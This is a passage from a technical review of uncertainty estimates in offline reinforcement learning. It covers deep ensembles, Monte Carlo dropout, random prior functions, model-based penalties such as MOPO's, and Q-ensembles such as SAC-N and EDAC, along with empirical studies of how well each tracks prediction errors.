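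### Simulations with a known truth

Shared errors also matter inside the range of the data. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, trained an ensemble of ten networks on 200 noisy samples from a known curve, with inputs between −1 and 1. They drew a band of 1.96 times the disagreement around the average prediction, which should contain the true curve about 95% of the time. It did so in fewer than 60% of the test cases, even though the test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs.

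A routine calibration check would have missed this. The noise, with a standard deviation of 10, was much larger than the disagreement, and the total uncertainty covered the noisy outcomes almost perfectly. The same thing can happen on real data, where nobody knows the true curve. On their largest dataset, with 463,715 training examples, the variance from disagreement was on average 2.4% of the predicted noise variance. Removing the disagreement would have narrowed the intervals by only about 1%, so the ensemble's 95.2% coverage there is hardly evidence about its disagreement.

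Hoffmann and Elster attribute the shortfall to treating each trained network's weights as exact. They add some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. The wider band that resulted covered the whole curve, though they call it somewhat conservative. In another simulation, with two inputs, adding more networks to the ensemble didn't improve the estimate.

Jiménez and colleagues showed that some of the error missing from an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty gets counted as noise in the data. Their test function wiggled rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and was simple but noisy on the right. On the left, regularization kept the networks from fitting the wiggles, and the ensemble predicted a lot of noise and little epistemic uncertainty when the reverse was true.

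The training loss explains the mistake. If a network misses a group of training examples by 7 and can't fit them better, its loss is lowest when it predicts noise with a standard deviation of 7, even if the outcomes have no noise. The bias is then counted as aleatoric uncertainty, and a penalty based on disagreement leaves it out. MOPO's penalty, which uses the largest predicted noise, would include it. But for an action with no training examples nearby, the predicted noise is an extrapolation, so even MOPO's penalty can't be relied on to include the bias.

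The same study also measured how much networks vary between datasets, which an ordinary ensemble leaves out. Jiménez and colleagues had made up the curve, so they could draw 20 fresh datasets and train ten networks on each. The combined variation was larger than the disagreement of an ordinary ten-member ensemble, which reflected only the randomness of training. Training each member on its own resample of the data should capture some of the missing variation, but those ensembles also underestimated the total. The researchers advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical applications. A penalty that is meant to be a valid bound needs an upper bound instead.

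### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting. On each training step, it switches off a random selection of units so the network can't rely on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the network repeatedly on the same input. The standard deviation of the outputs serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training takes less compute than for an ensemble because there is only one network.

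In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the method as approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over possible weights, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Computing a neural network's exact posterior is infeasible, so Gal and Ghahramani treat each random selection of units as a draw from an approximate posterior. The spread of the outputs then approximates the posterior uncertainty.

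The spread from dropout doesn't necessarily narrow as data accumulate, as a posterior should. In a network whose last hidden layer has 100 units, each contributing 0.1 to a prediction of 10, a fixed dropout rate of 10% gives the output a standard deviation of 0.33, with the usual rescaling of the units that stay on. If the prediction is correct and more data don't change the weights, the standard deviation will still be 0.33 after ten million examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made a similar objection in 2016, arguing that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, which a dropout rate that the user fixes in advance doesn't.

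Gaps in the data cause a different problem. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves limits on how the variance can change across inputs in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For dropout applied to the hidden units, the reason is short. Let $h_i(x)$ be the output of hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its weight in the final sum, and $p$ the dropout rate. The variance of the network's output is

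$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2\,h_i(x)^2$$

Along any straight line through the inputs, each $h_i^2$ is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola (or the mirror image). Such a curve is convex, and so is a sum of them. The variance halfway between two inputs is therefore at most the average of the variances at those inputs.

Suppose a driving dataset contains speeds around 20 km/h and around 80 km/h, but none in between. If the dropout variance is 0.04 at 20 km/h and 0.08 at 80 km/h, it can be at most 0.06 at 50 km/h, where there are no data. A penalty based on this variance therefore can't single out the gap, whatever the weights are. The formula also shows that an unfamiliar input gets zero uncertainty if it leaves all the hidden units at zero.

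The paper proves a related limit for a common kind of Bayesian network, in which the hidden layer's weights follow independent normal distributions. In these networks, the variance anywhere inside a cube centred on the origin is at most the sum of the variances at its corners. This bound is restrictive with one input, where the cube is a line segment with two ends, but much looser with ten inputs, where the cube has 1,024 corners. The dropout argument above requires a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, the variance can peak in the gap, but nothing guarantees that it will.

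### Ensembles and dropout on a pendulum

In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) compared three methods on the undergraduate physics exercise of working out the strength of gravity from a pendulum's motion. The networks received 13 measurements, including the pendulum's length and ten timings of its swing. The 90,000 simulated training examples had lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres and gravitational accelerations between 5 and 15 m/s².

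The three methods were a deep ensemble, a Bayesian neural network that learns a distribution for each weight, and concrete dropout, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its dropout rates from the data. Each gave ten predictions per input. Caldeira and Nord then tested them on pendulums longer than those in training, keeping gravity within the training range. They scored the calibration of the total uncertainty from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst possible).

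| Pendulum length | Deep ensemble | Bayesian network | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 m (as in training) | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.21 |

Dropout was the best calibrated method on familiar pendulums and by far the worst on unfamiliar ones. Its learned dropout rates had fallen below one in 10,000 in every layer. The networks had 300 hidden units, so fewer than 3% of runs would switch off even one of them, and for most inputs the ten predictions were identical. Learning the rate lets the spread shrink, but each layer uses a single rate for all inputs, so when the rate falls because the network fits its training data well, the spread also falls for inputs that the data don't cover.

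The ensemble stayed fairly well calibrated on longer pendulums, but it did badly when gravity was outside the training range. As the true value rose above 15, the networks of all three methods kept predicting values near 15 and never higher, an error of about 5 when the true value was 20. The ensemble's members disagreed more as gravity moved further from the training range, and Caldeira and Nord think this disagreement could flag unfamiliar inputs. But it severely understated the errors, because the members' predictions were still close to one another and far from the truth, as in the example of the five networks.

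They also found that an uncertainty estimate can score very well on calibration by being right on average, even if it doesn't distinguish noisy measurements from clean ones. When the timing noise varied only between 1% and 5% in training, all three methods predicted the same relative uncertainty for every pendulum, however noisy its measurements were.

### Evidence in favour of ensembles

Caldeira and Nord nevertheless recommended ensembles, which were the best or close to the best in all their tests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had reported in 2016 that ensembles matched or significantly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on their benchmarks. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested methods for estimating uncertainty under dataset shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data, and found that ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives.

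These are good reasons to prefer ensembles to dropout, but they concern the quality of the whole forecast, and the advantage may not come from disagreement between the ensemble's members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* An ensemble's total uncertainty about an image is the sum of its members' disagreement and their average individual uncertainty, which a member expresses by, for instance, giving a 60% probability to "cat". Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the difference in disagreement almost disappeared. Across 13 ensembles and several kinds of shift, it was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant.

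For these classifiers, then, disagreement adds little to what each network's own probabilities already show about whether an image is unfamiliar. The result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. A value network usually outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty, so disagreement has more to add there. The shifted images also still belonged to classes the networks had learned, and an action absent from the data could be a bigger change.

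Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend using disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty. They prove that an estimate made by retraining networks on many randomly reweighted versions of the dataset converges, with enough data, to the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. They then split the estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the randomness of training. An ordinary ensemble should capture only the part due to training.

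On four classification tasks, covering photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the reweighting contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much epistemic uncertainty as the randomness of training. The ensemble's estimate was close in size to the training part, and the two ranked the test examples similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. By this account, ensembles work because they capture roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the epistemic uncertainty.

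The proof's weak point, when applied to a safety penalty, is its assumption that the dataset is large and the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Correct specification removes one source of bias, and a large dataset removes most of the rest. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification can be unrealistic for neural networks and that the theory is weaker when data are scarce, and an unrecorded action is an extreme case of scarce data.

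They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce this quantity more effectively than collecting more data. This shows how much the quantity differs from epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. A bigger ensemble helps because averaging removes the randomness of training. But someone who penalizes unfamiliar actions wants to know what the missing data would have shown, and a bigger ensemble can't supply that information.

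### Disagreement in larger networks

Abe and colleagues suggested that disagreement may indicate where a network would benefit from being larger. They compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single classifier four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network made their largest improvements over one small network on mostly the same images.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random-feature models, which are networks with fixed random hidden units and a trainable last layer. They study models with more hidden units than training examples, so that each model can fit the data exactly. The average of infinitely many such models is the same function as one infinitely wide model. Write $h(x)$ for the prediction of one finite model and $h_\infty(x)$ for that of the infinitely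 wide one. Since $h_\infty$ is the average of $h$ over the random units, the variance among members is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

The variance measures how far a model of the given size typically lies from an infinitely large model trained on the same data. It doesn't reflect errors in the infinitely large model itself.

Earlier theory supported treating an ensemble's variance as uncertainty, but it assumed that the hidden units' outputs follow a joint bell curve. Under that assumption, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty has an exact Bayesian meaning. Dern and colleagues point out that ReLU units violate the assumption. When there are fewer inputs than training examples, the values that feed a unit on the training data determine its output everywhere else, whereas the bell-curve assumption leaves that output partly random. They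 find that without the assumption, the variance generally has no conventional interpretation as uncertainty. Their experiments with real neural networks on housing data showed the same pattern, but it was less pronounced, so the theorem simplifies how those networks behave.

If disagreement measures distance from a very large network, it should shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in several settings. In one, he treated whole ensembles as the members of a larger ensemble and measured the disagreement between their average predictions. The disagreement shrank as these sub-ensembles grew, even where there were no data. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, because averages of 64 networks vary only an eighth as much as single networks.

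Single networks behaved similarly. As Kirsch made simple classifiers of handwritten digits wider, their accuracy stayed about the same but they disagreed with each other less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. He hypothesizes that a wide network is in effect an ensemble of smaller ones whose differences average out, but notes that other explanations are possible.

In the same experiment, disagreement shrank as the networks widened, but it became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. The shrinkage matters for a penalty because $\lambda$ multiplies the size of the disagreement. A $\lambda$ tuned on small networks could be far too small for large ones, and an alarm whose threshold was chosen on small networks could stop going off.

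Infinitely wide networks can still disagree after training, contrary to Kirsch's further claim that they all converge to the same function. In the formula for such networks, each member keeps a remnant of its untrained output (the part in the bracket), and the remnants differ from member to member. The remnants, and with them the disagreement, vanish if every network outputs zero before training, as the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues do. In either case, the disagreement doesn't reflect the error in the part of the prediction that comes from the labels.

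### Random prior functions

Random prior functions help keep ensemble members from agreeing by default. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second network whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. If the fixed networks of two members output 3 and −2 for a recorded action with a reward of 10, the trainable networks learn to output 7 and 12. For an unrecorded action, there is no data to make the trainable networks offset the fixed ones, so the members tend to disagree even if they would have extrapolated identically without the fixed networks.

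A related method comes with a proof that its estimates are conservative. It draws a random function from a prior, for instance by giving a network random weights, and trains another network to copy that function at the state-action pairs in the dataset. The uncertainty estimate at a new pair is the squared copying error there, averaged over many random functions.

The copying network learns about the random function only from its values at the recorded pairs. Given those values, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all functions in the prior that match them, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. The average copying error therefore can't be smaller than the posterior variance, and poor training only makes the estimate more cautious.

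The proof assumes that the prior is a Gaussian process, for which the posterior variance depends on where the data are and not on the values observed there. Random networks approach a Gaussian process only as they become very wide. The proof also averages over all random functions, whereas practitioners use only a handful, whose average can fall below the bound by chance. In this simple form, the proof assumes that the recorded outcomes contain no noise.

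The assumption that matters most for safety is that the true function is a typical draw from the prior. Even if it holds, the proof bounds the variance and not the error. If the posterior variance at some action is 4, its standard deviation is 2, and an error larger than 4 still has a probability of nearly 5%. If the assumption fails, the uncertainty estimate can be small where the error is very large. Suppose a robot has recorded positions on both sides of a narrow hole in the floor, but none over it. Smooth random functions are easy to copy across such a short gap, so the estimated uncertainty over the hole is low.

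## How well uncertainty tracks the errors of learned dynamics models

Uncertainty estimates are easier to check for dynamics models than for most neural networks. Researchers can set a physics simulator to almost any state that an imagined rollout reaches, apply the same action, and compare the true next state with the model's prediction. They can then see whether the uncertainty estimate was high where the model was wrong.

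### From an ensemble to a penalty

For MOPO, Yu and colleagues trained seven networks on the recorded steps. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a bell curve for every state variable and for the reward. They used the five networks with the smallest errors on 1,000 held-out steps for simulation, but all seven to calculate the penalty. To simulate a step, the algorithm picks one of the five at random and draws the next state from its bell curves.

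Suppose three networks predict a robot's next speed as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Write $\mu_i$ for network $i$'s average, $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation and $\bar\mu$ for the mean of the averages. The three main penalties are then:

| Penalty | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | $\max_i \sigma_i$ | 0.3 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | $\max_{i,j}\lvert\mu_i-\mu_j\rvert$ | 0.4 |
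| Ensemble standard deviation | $\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2}$ | 0.25 |

The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended. It differs from disagreement because it also includes the noise that the networks predict.

Two other penalties compare whole bell curves. The first draws a next state from one network, computes its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability density) under every network, and takes the variance of the results. The second picks a network at random and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between its curve and the combined curve of the others.

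Measures of this kind depend heavily on the predicted noise. Suppose the averages of two networks are 0.1 apart, and the draw equals one of them. If both networks predict noise of 0.1, the variance of the log-likelihoods is about 0.06. If both predict noise of 0.01, the variance is 625.

### Ranking errors on familiar and exploitative behaviour

Lu and colleagues tested all of these penalties in 2021 on two simulated robots, the Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. They first trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot.

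The second test used behaviour that a penalty is supposed to prevent. They trained policies inside the model with no penalty, then selected the five whose return in the model most exceeded their return in the simulator. They recorded these policies' imagined rollouts and loaded each state and action into the simulator to get the true next state. This measures the error of a single prediction from a state that the model produced. MOPO's theory requires the penalty to cover this error.

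The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error, averaged over datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
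| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from the other networks | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best, though the first three penalties are close. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with the error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on the exploitative rollouts, but on Hopper it stayed at 0.79. If the penalty and the error follow a joint bell curve after suitable rescaling, a correlation of 0.82 means that the more uncertain of two random state-action pairs has the larger error about 81% of the time. At 0.61, this falls to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lu and colleagues concluded that penalties need to better detect the errors that arise in this kind of training.

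The two likelihood-based measures were nearly useless on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suggest that the first did poorly because likelihoods are sensitive, and the second because it was designed for agents with much less data.

Predicted noise does nearly as well as disagreement, even though these simulators have no randomness. A network's noise estimate also includes its own prediction errors, so in a deterministic environment the predicted noise is an estimate of error.

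A graded penalty should also grow in proportion to the error, which rank correlation doesn't measure. The linear correlations on the exploitative rollouts were lower, between 0.42 and 0.55 for the three better penalties. Even at 0.55, a linear fit to the penalty accounts for only about 30% of the variation in squared error.

Adding networks to the ensemble didn't reliably make the penalties track model error better. The best number depended on the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and sometimes more networks improved the ranking but weakened the linear correlation. The two penalties that take a maximum also tend to grow with the ensemble, since a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme value, so a weight $\lambda$ tuned for five networks may be too large for fifteen. The ensemble standard deviation was much more stable as networks were added.

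### Detecting the largest errors

A policy can do well in a model by exploiting a few very wrong predictions, so it matters whether the penalty identifies them. Lu and colleagues tested how well the penalty detected the largest errors in the exploitative rollouts. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25.

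The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen large error gets a higher penalty than a randomly chosen ordinary step. The average precision is calculated by gradually lowering the alarm threshold, recording the share of alarms so far that were correct each time it catches another large error, and averaging those shares once it has caught them all.

The two scores differ so much because large errors are rare. Suppose the rollouts contain 10,000 steps, of which 100 have large errors. If an alarm catches 80 of them and goes off on just 5% of the other 9,900 steps, it raises 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare large errors are, and random guessing always scores 0.5. The average precision of random guessing equals the share of steps with large errors, here 0.01, so 0.25 is far better than chance even though most alarms may be false. For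 the worst 10% of errors, the AUC was slightly lower, at 0.90, but the average precision was 0.55.

False alarms make an agent too cautious, while a missed error could make it reckless. AUC and average precision don't show how many errors a particular threshold would miss. In the example with 10,000 steps, an ensemble could have an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.25 even if one in twenty large errors got a lower penalty than every ordinary step.

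The penalties were worse at detecting state-action pairs far from their nearest neighbour in the dataset than at detecting large model errors. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 for the most distant 10% of pairs, compared with 0.90 for the 10% with the largest errors. For the most distant 1%, its AUC was 0.90 and its average precision was 0.18. The penalty can therefore be small for a pair far from the data. Lu and colleagues think this may be useful, because a model can be accurate far from its data and the agent can learn from those predictions.

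### Spikes of error along a rollout

Lu and colleagues found that the median error over 30,000 rollouts rose with the number of steps on nearly every dataset. In individual rollouts, however, errors came in spikes rather than building up steadily, and after a spike the model could return to accurate predictions or to states resembling the data. In their view, a longer rollout mainly gives a spike more chances to occur. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a spike, about 10% of five-step rollouts would contain at least one, compared with 64% of fifty-step rollouts.

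An algorithm can respond to high uncertainty at a step by ending the rollout, as MOReL does in theory, or by penalizing the step and continuing. Lu and colleagues lean towards continuing, since the later steps may be accurate and useful. This fits MOPO's lower bound, which allows rollouts to pass through states the model reached by mistake as long as the penalty covers the error at every step.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a robot will clear a wide gap, and then accurately predicts it running along the far side. The later steps should receive little or no penalty, so only the penalty on the jump can discourage the agent from attempting it. If that penalty is too small, the predicted rewards on the far side outweigh it. Ending the rollout at the jump removes those rewards, even if the uncertainty estimate is only just large enough to trigger the cut-off.

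Neither approach helps if the uncertainty estimate is low at the jump. A method that ends rollouts must also assign a low value to the state where they stop, as MOReL does with its HALT state. Otherwise the agent may bootstrap from a value estimate that no later step corrects. Sims and colleagues gave this explanation for the failure of existing methods with perfect dynamics.

### Comparing penalties by the returns they produce

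In 2020, Yu and colleagues compared two penalties by training policies with each. One was ensemble disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any network's prediction and the ensemble's average. The other was MOPO's usual penalty, the largest predicted noise. The table also includes their runs with the true error as the penalty.

| Task | Predicted noise | Disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
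| HalfCheetah, standard data | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker), standard data | 1,916 | 1,924 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, learning to jump | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 |
| Four-legged robot, running at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | not available |

On the standard datasets, predicted noise and disagreement performed almost identically. Predicted noise did better on the two tasks that required new behaviour, but with six training runs per method, each gap is only about twice its standard error. Using the networks' average predicted noise instead of the largest made little difference on the jumping task.

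These returns don't show which penalty was closer to the true error. On the two new tasks, Yu and colleagues generated the rollouts with random actions because this worked better than using the policy's own. Those runs therefore provide little evidence of how reliable the estimates are for actions that a policy favours because the model overrates them.

### The dispute over whether to use model uncertainty at all

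COMBO, an offline method from 2021, drops uncertainty estimates entirely. According to Lu and colleagues, the COMBO paper cited the poor calibration of these estimates when a learned policy departs from its data, and reported better results without them. COMBO also learns a dynamics model, but its caution comes from a training rule that makes the value estimates conservative.

The benchmark scores seemed to support this. Across twelve standard datasets, COMBO averaged 64.1. MOPO averaged 36.7 as originally reported, and 34.2 when Lu and colleagues ran it with their own code. Lu and colleagues replied that poor uncertainty estimates were only one possible reason for the gap. It could also have come from details of the code or a weakness in how MOPO turns uncertainty into pessimism.

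Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for MOPO and raised its average score to 65.2. The tuned version beat COMBO on seven of the twelve datasets. The best settings used the ensemble standard deviation or variance to estimate uncertainty on nine datasets and the largest predicted noise on the other three.

This answers the argument from scores well, because a method that uses uncertainty can match one that doesn't, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about reliability. The search took about 200 hours of computing per dataset and relied on tests in the real simulator, which an offline agent can't run. It also changed the rollout length from one or five steps in the original settings to as many as 47. Since short rollouts can inflate value estimates even when the model is perfect, some of the improvement may not come from better uncertainty estimates. The correlations that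 Lu and colleagues measured are more direct evidence, and suggest the estimates contain real but incomplete information about the errors.

### An ensemble that ranks errors well but understates them

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, dropped the explicit penalty but kept the ensemble. When their algorithm updates a value estimate, it uses whichever network in the ensemble gives the lowest result. In their plots, spikes in the spread of the networks' predictions coincide with sharp drops in the learned values.

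These plots show that the algorithm is cautious where the networks disagree. Taking the lowest result should produce this caution whether or not the predictions are wrong, and Lin and colleagues don't compare the spread of the predictions with their true errors. The caution does seem to help returns. When they picked a network at random instead of the worst one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by between 1% and 72%.

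Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions with their true errors. He tested the ensemble released from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, using ten 20-second episodes with 50 steps per second. He started the model from recorded states and compared its predictions with what happened next in the recording.

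Disagreement ranked the errors very well over the first 100 predicted steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation could arise because both disagreement and error grow with time, but disagreement also ranked the errors better than the step count alone did.

Even after one step, the average error was 8.3 times the average disagreement. If the errors followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was the disagreement, 68% of them would be no larger than the disagreement, but only 16% were. Multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 would raise that share to 68%. After 100 steps, the share was only 4.6%, and the disagreement would have to be multiplied by 31 to reach 68%.

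A larger $\lambda$ can make up for a constant factor. The growth from 6.6 to 31 is less damaging than it looks, because the 31 includes errors accumulated over the rollout, and MOPO's bound only requires the penalty to cover the new error at each step. The more serious problem is that a multiplier chosen to cover 68% of errors leaves nearly a third uncovered. Singh also found more very large errors than a bell curve would predict. Even when he fitted a separate multiplier for each rollout length, twice the rescaled disagreement covered 84% of the errors at 100 steps instead of the expected 95%.

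The ensemble's disagreement was so small partly because its five members share most of their layers, which makes 89% of each member's parameters identical to the others'. Singh trained new ensembles with and without this sharing and tested them on two held-out episodes. With shared layers, the average squared one-step error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied, and with fully separate networks it was 2.6 times. The comparison used only four independent stretches of recording. The separate networks also had more parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

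The released program also feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member after each step, so their rollouts never diverge. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors at 100 steps that were no larger than the members' disagreement rose from 4.6% to 33%.

MOPO's penalty would have been even less use here. The predicted noise in the released ensemble was 1,827 times smaller than the average one-step error, because of the way the networks were trained. The program draws a prediction from each network's bell curve and scores it by its squared distance from the recorded outcome $y$. For a network with average $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$, the expected score is

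$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise can only make this score worse, so training pushes it towards zero however inaccurate the predictions are. With maximum likelihood training, a network that predicts less noise than its misses warrant pays for it in the loss. The two penalties did about equally well in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, but that result clearly doesn't carry over to an ensemble with a different loss.

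Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so we don't know how the small disagreement would affect an agent. The released ensemble may also have trained on some of the test episodes. Its correlation of 0.90 applies to recorded behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the 0.61 that Lu and colleagues found on HalfCheetah when policies were exploiting the model.

### World models that learn from images

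A world model that learns from camera images usually compresses each image into a list of numbers, called features, and predicts how they will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains a separate ensemble to predict the next features from the current ones and the action. The paper warns that the spread of an ensemble's predictions can combine two things: randomness in how the features change, and a lack of knowledge. An unfamiliar scene can also go undetected if it gets familiar features, as can happen in ensembles with shared layers.

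Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how well disagreement between predictors ranks errors in such models. One test, on a version of the HalfCheetah running task, used five predictors with different starting weights and features from the same fixed image network. On situations and actions typical of a policy for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. On random situations and actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Less familiar starting situations and less familiar actions each weakened the correlation.

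The correlation also varied between kinds of world model. In two other families, it was 0.776 and 0.417 across more and less familiar situations. Vakalis tried to improve the ranking by combining disagreement with distance from the training data, but a formula that slightly improved it in the first family slightly worsened it in the other two. She also cites Berger and colleagues (2026), who reported that disagreement can fall during a rollout while the physical error grows.

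Errors in features aren't always a good guide to errors that matter for the task. In another test on the same robot, Vakalis changed the actions briefly and compared the predicted effect on the robot's speed five steps later with the real effect. Three models predicted the overall change in features fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the predicted change that encoded speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and about twice as large. The models' speed predictions were therefore worse than assuming the actions had no effect. An uncertainty estimate could rank the feature errors perfectly and still give a small penalty to an action whose effect on the task was badly mispredicted.

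## Ensembles of value functions and what their benchmark success shows

An agent can also estimate uncertainty without a dynamics model by measuring the disagreement among several Q-functions. Q-functions predict total future reward, so a mistake that doesn't affect the task shouldn't add to the disagreement. But the true value of a state-action pair is harder to find than the true next state, because it requires setting the simulator to that pair and running the policy to the end of the episode, perhaps many times. Researchers have mostly judged value ensembles by how well the resulting policies score on benchmarks.

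### The minimum as a penalty

Many agents that learn by trial and error keep two Q-functions and train both towards the lower of the two estimates, which limits overestimation. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, increased the number from two to $N$ and added no other safeguard. In their method, SAC-N, every network trains towards the same target,

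$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')$$

and the policy favours actions whose lowest estimate is high. (The full method also rewards the policy for varying its actions, which doesn't matter here.)

Taking the minimum has about the same effect as subtracting a multiple of the spread. If the $N$ estimates for a pair are independent draws from a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of them averages about $m - c_N\sigma$. The multiplier $c_N$ depends only on the number of networks:

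| Networks $N$ | 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier $c_N$ | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

For an action with a mean estimate of 50 and a spread of 4, the minimum is about 44 with 10 networks and 38 with 500. Adding networks therefore has the same effect as raising the weight $\lambda$, but it takes a lot of computation, since using fifty times as many networks does not quite double the multiplier on the spread.

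An and colleagues checked whether this penalty falls more heavily on unfamiliar actions. While training ten networks on a HalfCheetah dataset, they compared actions from the policy that had collected the data with actions drawn uniformly at random. Throughout training, the networks' value estimates for the random actions had a larger spread and a much larger gap between the mean and the minimum. Adding networks widened the difference between the two sets of actions.

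The comparison with random actions shows that the spread of the networks' estimates separates familiar actions from very unfamiliar ones. The test is easy because most random actions are far from anything in the data. A trained policy instead selects actions whose lowest estimate is high, including any unfamiliar action that all the networks overestimate. The comparison also doesn't show how large the value errors were.

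### Directions without a penalty

On one Hopper dataset, SAC-N needed 500 networks to learn stably. An and colleagues found that scores were lower when the networks' value estimates tended to increase with the same changes to an action.

Suppose three networks agree on the value of a recorded action for a robot with a hip and a knee. For each extra unit of knee torque, they predict changes in value of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Changing the knee torque therefore increases the spread of their predictions, and the penalty discourages it. For each extra unit of hip torque, all three predict an increase of 1. This adds no spread, so the lowest prediction also rises by 1 per unit, and the policy will push the hip torque away from the recorded values without any penalty, whether or not the predictions are right.

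Their remedy, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that makes the networks' slopes at recorded actions differ. EDAC matched or beat earlier methods on most of the datasets tested, with about a tenth as many networks as SAC-N. The additional disagreement comes from this term, whose strength the user tunes, and it does not show where the values are wrong. It can still help because it makes the penalty grow in every direction away from the data.

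### How a shared target can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N subtracts its penalty inside a training target that all the networks share. Many other methods do the same, but *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this can produce a bonus instead of a penalty.

They compared two ways of training an ensemble. In both, the agent ends up choosing actions by the mean estimate $\bar Q$ minus the standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. With independent targets, network $m$ learns only from its own estimate for the next step:

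$$y_m = r + \gamma\, Q_m(s',a')$$

With a shared target, every network learns from the penalized estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \sigma_Q(s',a')\big]$$

The second version can fail because lowering a target in one place can raise a prediction elsewhere. Suppose the networks fit targets $y_0$ and $y_1$ for recorded pairs at positions 0 and 1, then extrapolate in a straight line to an unrecorded pair at position 2, where they predict $2y_1 - y_0$. If disagreement about what follows the pair at 0 lowers the shared target $y_0$ by 5, every network's prediction at 2 rises by 5. If the spread at 2 is only 3, subtracting it still leaves the estimate 2 points higher than it would have been without any pessimism.

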